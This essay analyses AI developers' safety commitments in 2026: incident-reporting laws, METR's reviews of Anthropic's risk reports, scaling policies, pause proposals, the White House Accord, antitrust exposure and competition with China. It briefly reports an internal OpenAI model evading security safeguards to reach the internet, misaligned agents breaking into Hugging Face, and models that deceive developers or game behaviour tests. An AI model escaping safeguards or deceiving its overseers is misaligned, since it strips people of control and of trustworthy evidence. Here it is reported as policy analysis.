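AI makes it harder to choose how long to wait before publishing a flaw. Keeping a flaw secret is useful only if attackers are unlikely to find it themselves in the meantime. Suppose ten hostile groups each have a 0.1% chance a week of finding a particular flaw. Over 13 weeks, roughly 90 days, the chance that at least one succeeds is 12%. If AI raises each group's chance to 1% a week, that combined chance rises to 73%. Cutting the wait to four weeks would lower it to 33%, but maintainers would have less time to fix flaws just as AI increases the number of reports they receive. Many of these reports are worthless, as the volunteers who run curl found.

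Attackers can also study a fix to find the flaw it repairs, then attack people who haven't installed it. AI may help them more with this than with finding new flaws. In April 2026 Anthropic withheld its Claude Mythos Preview model from general release because of its hacking ability, and gave selected organisations access so they could secure their software first. Epoch AI (2026), in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?*, found a real jump in the model's ability to exploit flaws, but it was unclear how much the model helped in practice with finding them.

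Anthropic's scheme extended the old custom of giving defenders a head start from single flaws to a tool, which they could use before its wider release. But Anthropic, a private company, chose the defenders, and a volunteer project or hospital outside the group had to rely on whatever fixes the members published.

### Duties to report

The Frontier Model Forum distinguishes information sharing, which is voluntary and can go in any direction, from incident reporting, in which a company tells an authority about an incident within a set time. Laws have begun to require incident reporting, while sharing still depends on goodwill:

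| Arrangement | Who tells whom | Deadline | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier Model Forum agreement | Members tell one another | None made public | None made public |
| California's SB 53 | Frontier developers tell the state | 15 days | Up to $1 million per violation |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Large developers tell the state | 72 hours | Up to $1 million for a first violation |
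| Paris Call | Signatories alert one another | None | None |
| US-China incident channel | Governments tell each other | None made public | None made public |

*New York RAISE Act* (The Paypers, 2026) sets out the terms of both state laws. By the calculation above, a $1 million fine does little on its own. If a hidden incident has a one-in-twenty chance of coming out, the fine adds $50,000 to the expected cost of silence. SB 53's whistleblower protection may matter more, because it raises the chance that the incident comes out. A small fine could even lead a company to treat silence as something it can pay for, as the day-care fine may have done with lateness.

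SB 53 also defines a reportable incident narrowly. It covers deaths and injuries from stolen model weights or loss of control, and harm from a catastrophic risk that materialises. It also covers a model that deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe, unless this happens in a test designed to provoke that behaviour. Nobody was hurt in the Hugging Face break-in, so whether the law covered it depends mostly on how one reads the deception clause. The reports go to the state's emergency office, which will publish only anonymous yearly summaries. Rivals who need a warning within days would still have to get it from the company.

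Six countries and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security on 9 November 2026. The Next Web (2026), in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth*, reports that the signatories promised to share alerts about serious incidents, but that the United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign. Axios (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*, reports plans for a channel between the two governments for AI incidents. Each government would then face the same problem as the developers on a larger scale, because warning its rival about an accident would also reveal how advanced its own AI was.

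### What outsiders still cannot check

Outsiders now see more of AI developers' internal work than they used to. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* describes a pilot study of the AI agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI use internally, in which all four companies took part. Outside review can also change what companies publish. After METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February risk report, it expected the company to revise the public version along the lines the two had discussed.

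The limits are clearest in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), which examined the company's August report. Anthropic had concluded that there was a low risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models, which pursue goals their developers did not intend. The METR reviewers thought this was probably right, but mainly because the models were not yet capable enough, rather than because of Anthropic's safeguards or training. They were not confident that the company's methods would detect a higher risk. They had read the internal version of the report, and examples missing from the public one led them to think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than it looked from outside.

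Anthropic had the right to veto that review and redact any part of it, but it redacted nothing. The reviewers had worked only from the company's report. When METR got much deeper access for its November study of AI-assisted research, Anthropic redacted most of the best evidence. Deeper access may therefore leave an outsider able to publish less. METR can still tell readers when a redaction matters to its conclusions, but they can't weigh the missing evidence themselves. This matters because METR and Anthropic did not fully agree. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR accepted that the risk from the company's models in mid-July was low, but thought the models had plausibly already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

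Amodei proposes that METR staff work inside Anthropic with access like an employee's. Gyges (2026) objects in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that Anthropic can withdraw that access at any time, and that METR staff have close social ties to the people they assess. A law could stop Anthropic from withdrawing access. Illinois will require yearly independent audits of large frontier developers from 2028, according to Morrison Foerster (2026) in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*.

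Ajeya Cotra, who was one of the investigators at OpenAI, argues in a personal essay that talk of auditing is premature (Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*). Nobody has a settled way to measure whether a powerful model would try to escape human control. Companies publish their models' scores on tests of good behaviour, but outsiders can't easily tell whether training has just taught the models to pass those tests.

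## How AI developers hold back capabilities

When a developer breaks a promise to hold back a stronger model, its rivals usually find out eventually because the developer wants to sell the model, whereas nobody may ever learn that it kept a safety warning to itself. But the developer can avoid breaking the promise by rewriting it first.

### Promises that one company makes alone

Anthropic published its first Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. The policy sorted models into levels by how dangerous they might be and set out the protections each level needed. According to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the research centre GovAI, Anthropic committed to pausing development and deployment if it couldn't put the next level's protections in place before its models reached that level.

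This promise did not depend on what rivals did. A developer that pauses while the others race gets S, the payoff for being cheated, so Anthropic was in effect agreeing to accept S if its safety work fell behind. But it could revise the policy at any time, and it had warned that it might drop key commitments if other developers were not keeping similar ones.

On 24 February 2026, Anthropic ended its pledge to pause and replaced it with more flexible responses in version 3.0 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), Semafor reported. One executive told Time that the company saw little point in binding itself alone "if competitors are blazing ahead." The new version has an appendix called "Commitments Related to Competitors."

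By then rivals were moving fast, and the chief executives of both Anthropic and Google DeepMind had suggested that no company could slow down alone without help from regulators, which had only partly arrived. GovAI points out that company frameworks like Anthropic's became a foundation for California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act. The practice of publishing safety plans had therefore spread into law, but the promise to pause had not. That promise was also probably getting harder to keep. A promise to stop at a certain level is easy to keep while every model is far below it, and within weeks of the change Anthropic announced a model that it thought too dangerous to release widely.

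Anthropic lists four versions from the policy's first 29 months and five more between February and July 2026. These frequent revisions may improve the policy, but they also make it harder for rivals to rely on.

OpenAI had made its safety policy depend partly on its rivals' conduct ten months before Anthropic did. In April 2025 it revised its Preparedness Framework, which serves much the same purpose as Anthropic's policy, to say that it might adjust its safeguards if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable ones. It promised to acknowledge any such change publicly, to check that the change would not meaningfully raise the overall risk of severe harm, and to remain more protective than the rival. Three months earlier, the Chinese developer DeepSeek had released R1, a cheap open model that came close to OpenAI's best reasoning model of the time. That may have influenced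 the clause, though OpenAI also had many American competitors.

The clause resembles the retaliation in tit-for-tat, but it would hardly affect the rival that defected first. A rancher who lets his herd wander in retaliation hurts the neighbour who cheated him, whereas if OpenAI relaxed its safeguards, the extra risk would fall mostly on the public. The clause therefore spares OpenAI the sucker's payoff (S) but does little to deter anyone.

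Anthropic limited the release of Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, which was an act of restraint rather than a promise of it. The restraint lasted about two months. In June, The Decoder reported, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, the first public model of the same class. Anthropic did not ask any rival to hold back too. It could wait because it was ahead and was delaying only the sale of one model, not work on the next.

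### The calls for a joint slowdown

By June 2026, Anthropic had written in an essay on recursive self-improvement (AI systems designing their own successors) that it expected to slow down or pause if other developers near the frontier verifiably did the same (Felstead, 2026, *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*). It argued that pausing alone would only change which developer was ahead. A credible pause would need several well-funded developers in several countries to stop, each able to check that the others had, and to agree on what starts the pause, what ends it, and who decides.

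This is a statement of conditional cooperation. Its weakness is that if every developer waits for the others to stop, nobody goes first. Felstead recalls that a 2023 open letter asking all AI labs to pause for six months attracted tens of thousands of signatures. No lab paused, because none could be confident that the others would follow.

*Pacing the Frontier* (July 2026), a statement signed by 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies, warned that AI might soon automate AI research and outrun people's ability to control the results. It argued that each company and country was under heavy pressure not to slow down alone. The signatories included Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta's AI division. Nearly half of the early signatories worked at Anthropic.

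The statement committed no company to anything. It asked the United States government to support an international effort to develop the tools for pacing, and Fortune (2026) called its language careful and slightly vague. That caution may have been wise, because in the previous two months the government had forced Anthropic to suspend Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for several weeks under export controls, and had made OpenAI delay the full release of GPT-5.6. The statement can still change what people expect. John Schulman, the chief scientist of Thinking Machines, wrote that he signed because it "helps establish common knowledge" that coordination may be needed. Two developers who would both prefer to slow down can't act on that preference until each knows the other shares it.

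OpenAI stopped training for a more immediate reason. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, told interviewers that the Hugging Face break-in had forced the company to pause, according to *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (Axios, 2026). He also thought that developers might have to pace AI so that society had time to prepare. *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) reports that in September OpenAI delayed training its most powerful models after an internal model got around security safeguards and reached the internet without permission.

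Amodei's essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* appeared on 12 September. He thought that pausing had made little sense in 2023, because the models were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers. He changed his mind because AI had begun to speed up its own development and the Hugging Face incident had shown what a group of misaligned agents might do. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm could take over much of the internet. He wanted training to continue, but with companies taking enough time to make each model safe and outsiders confirming that they had.

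His plan had three steps, which developers could take in any order. Each company would let outside evaluators work inside it, and Anthropic committed to this immediately. Companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the speed of unchecked progress, with government support where the law required it. Democratic governments would also try to coordinate with authoritarian ones.

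Altman and Elon Musk, who runs the AI developer xAI, both responded favourably. Two days after the essay, Altman announced that OpenAI would not wait for an antitrust exemption or legislation, and news of its safety work with Anthropic and Google DeepMind came a day later. The Google researcher Stephanie Chan noted in her comment on the July statement that Demis Hassabis, Google DeepMind's chief executive, had already supported having the ability to slow down. Cheng (2026), in *Inside Anthropic and OpenAI's Move to Slow AI*, called it a rare moment of agreement between the major laboratories but thought other forces were still pushing them to speed up.

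### The Accord and the November delay

On 29 September, President Trump and six executives, from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chip maker NVIDIA, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Trump has told federal agencies to use "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence." *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the four layers of checks in the two-page accord. Companies should monitor their models' abilities and behaviour during training and use. An internal team should check that the monitoring works, and an independent outside auditor should check it again. A committee of independent directors should receive all the reports and see that problems get fixed.

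Under the Accord, the companies also agreed to meet regularly to set standards. It creates no legal duties, though Trump called it morally binding. None of its four layers limits how fast a company may train a stronger model. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." NVIDIA's signature also shows that the Accord is far from a slowdown, since NVIDIA earns more when developers buy more computing power.

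On 9 November Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2, and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra was in use the same month. These releases did not break any promise, because pacing as Amodei defined it allows steady releases. But a rival watching only the releases could not have told whether any developer was slowing down.

On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining, the long first stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Anthropic wanted time to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights, the files anyone would need to copy it. It also moved more than 100 technical staff from teams that push the frontier to safety projects (Rojas, 2026, *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*). Under a new experimental rule, after training a model that "advances the frontier," Anthropic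 will wait 14 days before using it in research to make future models more capable.

Amodei stressed that no incident had prompted the delay. He called six weeks "very substantial" in a passage that StanislavKrym posted on the forum LessWrong in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026). He estimated that American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If Anthropic's lead were three months, the delay would use up nearly half of it.

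Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, published their own statement, *People must remain in control of the future*, later that day. It proposes limits on how capable AI may become relative to people, but also calls it imperative to keep building smarter AI. The limits would rise as safety measures improved, and developers would have to show that they had enough safeguards before passing each threshold. In a short commentary of the same title, Downes (2026) notes that the statement refers to perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, as a way to track progress. He reads the whole proposal as a fancy way of saying that there are no limits. That reading is harsh, but OpenAI did not attach a number or a date to any limit on itself.

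### Does restraint depend on rivals?

The companies have given different answers at different times:

| Step | Did it depend on rivals? |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's 2023 pledge to pause | No, though Anthropic could revise it |
| OpenAI's 2025 clause | Yes, since a rival's risky release could loosen its safeguards |
| Anthropic's 2026 policy | Yes, because it dropped the pledge with competitors in mind |
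| Anthropic's June 2026 offer | Yes, if others verifiably paused |
| OpenAI's pauses in 2026 | No, its own models' behaviour prompted them |
| Anthropic's November delay | No |

These companies' general promises about the future have usually come to depend on what rivals do, but their actual pauses have been short, unilateral and made for their own reasons. The reciprocity norm therefore explains the promises better than the pauses. When OpenAI paused, it had just learned that its agents could break into other companies' computers, so continuing to train might have been worse for it than waiting. For a few weeks, T (the payoff from defecting while a rival cooperates) was probably below R (the payoff from mutual cooperation), and a company in that position doesn't need a rival's cooperation to hold back.

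Under the self-enforcement condition, a party holds back from cheating because it would lose later when rivals withdrew their own restraint. No rival has promised Anthropic anything in return for its delay or its 14-day rule, so rivals would have no restraint to withdraw if Anthropic broke the rule. Anthropic would instead lose its standing with staff, customers and the public, so the rule depends on how much those people care about it and how much Anthropic needs them.

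Suppose the other developers did adopt the rule, and that a breach, if detected, brings a future loss of 8, as in the ranchers' example. Two extra weeks of a new model's help might be worth only 0.5, so the bargain would hold if the chance of detection, q, were above about 0.06. Amodei would like a law with a waiting period of 60 to 90 days. At 90 days the gain from cheating would be about six times as large, say 3.2, and q would have to be above about 0.4. The longer wait is meant to make cooperation more valuable, and if it did, the required q would be lower. Still, a short wait is easy to keep partly because there is little to gain by breaking it.

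Lifland (2026), of the forecasting group AI Futures Project, estimated in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* how much such rules would delay AI progress. In the group's model, if a developer kept to a 14-day wait throughout the period of fastest progress, the full automation of AI research would come about two weeks later, and the automation of nearly all office work about four weeks later. A wait of 60 to 90 days would delay the first by about two months and the second by three and a half to five months. Anthropic's six-week delay in pretraining would put off dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, because the rest of its research is continuing.

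These figures are medians from a model with very wide uncertainty, and Lifland thinks the last one is slightly too low. They also measure only delay, whereas Anthropic's stated aims were better security and alignment. Six weeks might usefully improve both, even if the next model's abilities are barely delayed. Lifland accepts that the 14-day rule is worth having, partly as practice.

### Who would notice a breach

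| Commitment | What would break it | Who could see | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Accord's checks | Skipping an audit or ignoring its findings | The auditor and the board committee | No legal penalty |
| Anthropic's embedded evaluators | Narrowing or ending their access | The evaluators | Bad publicity |
| Anthropic's delay | Starting pretraining before January | Staff, and evaluators with enough access | Bad publicity and unhappy staff |
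| Anthropic's 14-day rule | Using a new model in capabilities research too soon | Staff, and evaluators with enough access | Bad publicity and unhappy staff |
| OpenAI's proposed limits | Unclear until OpenAI sets figures | Nobody yet | None |

Most of these breaches would happen inside a company. Someone also has to decide which models "advance the frontier" and so fall under the 14-day rule. Lifland's group prefers capping the computing power that a developer spends on AI research to blocking models above certain capability thresholds until safety catches up. People can count computing power, but they can argue for months about whether a model is safe enough.

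To address the problem of detection, Amodei proposes embedded evaluators, outsiders from groups like METR who have a desk inside the company and roughly an employee's access. They would check whether the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and assess its training methods as well as its finished models. Amodei reports in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that Anthropic has begun working with such evaluators and that the Accord recommended similar steps to the whole industry. The Accord's outside auditor is a weaker version because someone who tests a company's controls from time to time sees much less than someone who works there.

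An evaluator raises q, the chance that a breach becomes known, only by spotting and reporting breaches. If an evaluator would spot 80% of breaches but feels able to report only half of those, q is 0.4. With a future loss of 8, as in the ranchers' example, that deters any breach worth up to 3.2. If the evaluator could report every breach it spotted, the limit would double to 6.4.

Amodei compares embedded evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators place in banks. Dave Karpf, a critic who has written for years about technology executives' manifestos, doubts that the evaluators would speak freely. *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) argues that bank supervisors matter because a government sends them and can impose severe fines. Karpf also asks who would pay the evaluators. Anthropic advertises junior jobs at around $400,000 a year, and he argues that an evaluator working beside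 its staff for a fifth of that would eventually apply for one. He compares the evaluators to Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that audited the energy company Enron before Enron collapsed.

Amodei's November essay answers part of this objection. He wants a law that would make every frontier company accept embedded evaluators, require independent testing, and let the government block both releases and internal training that pose an unacceptable risk. Under such a law, Anthropic could no longer remove the evaluators. But Congress has not passed one. *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reports that the vice president praised working with AI companies instead of regulating them when the White House presented the Accord. The law also would not settle the question of pay unless it provided the money.

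### Share sales

Anthropic filed a draft for an initial public offering in early June 2026 and was preparing to tell investors that its potential market exceeded $30 trillion. Karpf accepts that Amodei's worry is genuine but thinks it comes second to his commercial ambitions, because he was "not worried enough to delay going public."

A share sale strains restraint in the same way a boom does. Investors set the price partly by who seems to be ahead, so a lead in the months before the sale is worth more than the same lead a year later. In the ranchers' game, a cheat gains 2 and risks losing 8. If the chance of detection is 0.5, the bargain fails once the season of the sale counts more than twice as much as an ordinary one. If the chance is 0.9, the bargain holds until that season counts more than 3.6 times as much. A company that wants rivals to trust it during a share sale therefore has a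 good reason to let evaluators in beforehand, since they make cheating easier to detect.

Anthropic announced its six-week delay while it was preparing to sell shares, which is some evidence against Karpf. The evidence is not strong, because the delay affects an unreleased generation of models and does not change what customers can buy today. A better test would be a delay that reduced sales in the months investors look at most closely.

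Going public might make restraint easier or harder. Shareholders who can sue over hidden risks would give executives a reason to disclose them. But shareholders would also push for growth every quarter, which leads a company to give less weight to future payoffs. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, a legal form that lets directors weigh a public purpose against profit but doesn't require them to choose restraint.

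### Competition law

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American law against cartels, prohibits agreements that restrain trade. Courts usually weigh an agreement's benefits against its harms under the rule of reason, but some agreements are illegal per se, meaning that courts condemn them without hearing the justification. Felstead explains that agreements between competitors to limit output are the standard example, and that a joint pause is on its face an agreement between competitors to stop developing and releasing products.

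A safety argument might not protect an agreement among AI developers to hold back capabilities from antitrust law. An association of engineers defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would lead to dangerous work, and the Supreme Court called this argument a "frontal assault" on the policy of the Sherman Act. Felstead thinks a court might be more generous about AI, because a disaster would mostly harm people who were not the developers' customers. But a company's lawyers would still have to consider the risk of years of litigation and triple damages.

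The legal risk grows with the strength of the agreement. *Coordinated Pausing*, by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett, sets out four versions of a scheme in which a developer stops work on a model that fails a test for dangerous abilities, and other developers pause work on similar models. Developers could pause voluntarily, with only public pressure to make them do so, agree together to pause, each sign up with a shared auditor, or be required to pause by law. Felstead finds little legal risk in the voluntary version, a lot in the collective agreement, and something in between when an auditor runs the scheme. A legal duty would largely remove the risk, because the companies would be obeying a statute rather than conspiring with each other.

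Commitment, notice, verification and penalties for defection make a pause hold, but they also prove to a court that an agreement exists. Competition law therefore pushes developers towards the weakest form of tacit bargain. Even the fear of a lawsuit can make a pause harder to sustain. If the expected legal cost of joint restraint were 1 a season in the ranchers' game, the payoff from joint restraint, R, would fall from 3 to 2, and the detection chance needed to keep the bargain would rise from 0.25 to 0.75.

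On 18 September, four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Musk's AI company, alleging that the companies had agreed to slow the improvement of competing products. Stan (2026) reports in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* that the complaint relies almost entirely on public statements. The plaintiffs treat Amodei's essay as the offer, Altman's response as the acceptance, and the news that the companies had been working together for weeks as the confirmation. Amodei had written that certain safety conversations would need a narrow waiver, and the plaintiffs cite this as evidence that the companies knew the risk. They do not allege that the companies' safety concerns are fake.

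Companies learn from each other's public statements that others might hold back, but since the lawsuit, those statements can also appear in a complaint. A company is safest if it acts alone and gives its own reasons. Anthropic's November delay fits that pattern, whether or not lawyers influenced it.

The Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission have opened an inquiry into guidance on collaboration between competitors. Felstead suggests that the agencies could explain when a court should weigh a safety pause instead of condemning it outright. An earlier article in Lawfare proposed that Congress create a protected category for safety work, perhaps modelled on the exemption for sharing cybersecurity information.

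Other critics think the antitrust exemption is the real aim. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request "a ruse." The Patriot Post's *Against AI Regulatory Capture* (2026) says, "Stop pretending antitrust law has to be suspended so you can form a cartel." The suspicion is reasonable, because firms that slow down together can also save money, and customers would struggle to tell a safety delay from an ordinary cartel's. Felstead also opposes a general exemption, but he wants a narrow one with conditions that exclude ordinary collusion. An outside evaluator would also help by confirming that the developers were using the extra time for safety work.

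### Chinese developers

No Chinese company signed the Accord, and Chinese developers are not bound by what American ones agree to. Ilya Sutskever, who runs the developer Safe Superintelligence, wrote beside his signature on the July statement that pacing "works only if it is done internationally." French nuclear tests did little harm to the 1958 test moratorium, but Chinese AI developers are much closer to the leading AI developers than France was to the leading nuclear powers.

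Amodei estimates that American models are usually 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. If Chinese developers continue at full speed, American companies can delay by a total of 6 to 12 months before losing that lead, whether they pause or slow down over a longer period. Amodei wrote in September that "even an extra year or two" could greatly reduce the risk, but by his estimate the lead allows one year at most.

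Lifland's main objection is that making the risk very small would take many years of slower progress, which he believes is impossible without a deal with China. He would pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States is serious, and then try hard to negotiate. If China refused, American developers would resume, but only as fast as they needed to stay ahead.

Amodei considers a full pause neither feasible nor desirable. He does not want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first, though he says Anthropic would stop if it ever concluded that nobody could build AI safely. He supports strict controls on chip exports to China to extend the lead, and he welcomes the hotline for AI incidents that the two governments have set up. Chinese developers that learn by copying American models would also slow down if those models improved more slowly, so the calculation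 above may be too pessimistic.

The disagreement depends largely on how long it will take to learn to control very capable AI. A domestic slowdown and export controls might provide a year for that work, but they can't provide ten. Under Amodei's plan, the United States would have less to offer China in a negotiation once it had used up its lead. Lifland's plan would give up some of that lead by pausing before China had promised anything. Under either plan, China would have to believe that American companies were holding back, so the outside checks that Amodei wants for domestic reasons would also matter abroad.

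### Whose interests restraint serves

David Sacks, the investor who became President Trump's AI adviser, accused Anthropic in October 2025 of pursuing regulatory capture by spreading fear. Regulatory capture means that an industry shapes the rules to suit itself, for instance by supporting rules that it can easily meet and smaller competitors can't. Karpf, who wants more regulation than Sacks does, makes a similar charge, that Amodei asks for the kinds of testing and auditing Anthropic already does. In *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI*, Noah (2026) takes a position between the two, arguing that Trump is wrong to think AI needs no rules, but that the companies should not write them.

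A joint slowdown would also suit whoever is ahead when it starts. Karpf wrote in September that Anthropic was winning the race. If every company slowed by the same amount, Anthropic would keep its place, while a company in fourth place would lose its chance to overtake. In Roussel and colleagues' model, the leader is also content to pause, while the follower would rather race.

Some of what Amodei asks for is hard to explain as regulatory capture. He opposes a federal law that would stop states from passing stricter rules, and he wants AI companies to remain liable for harm they cause through carelessness even when they follow the rules. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, strongly agrees with him on both points. A company that wanted a comfortable set of rules would normally ask for a single national standard and protection from lawsuits. Anthropic's motives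 may well be mixed, and it is more useful to ask whether a proposed rule would bind Anthropic after Anthropic stopped liking it, which the 2023 pledge to pause failed to do.

Mowshowitz himself objects to the strategy behind Anthropic. Amodei calls it the "Race to the Top," in which Anthropic builds frontier models carefully and its example pushes others to do the same. Amodei's best evidence is that companies almost always become more interested in a safety practice when recruits who turned them down say it was the reason they chose Anthropic. If he is right, restraint brings some reward even when rivals do not show restraint in return.

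Mowshowitz answers that Anthropic also speeds up the capabilities race by being at the front, and that what it calls the top is still far from safe enough. He notes that Amodei accepts that a company can set an example from second place, though less effectively. He also worries a little about the recruitment evidence, because candidates who want to fit in at Anthropic have a reason to praise its safety practices.

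Amodei acknowledges that leading the field also accelerates it, but says Anthropic has several times given up revenue or a large part of its lead for the sake of its mission. Mowshowitz agrees that it has sometimes done so, but not always. The recruitment effect could keep working without an agreement between companies, which makes it useful where competition law discourages one. But it depends on skilled people being scarce, and the companies are trying to automate the research those people do.
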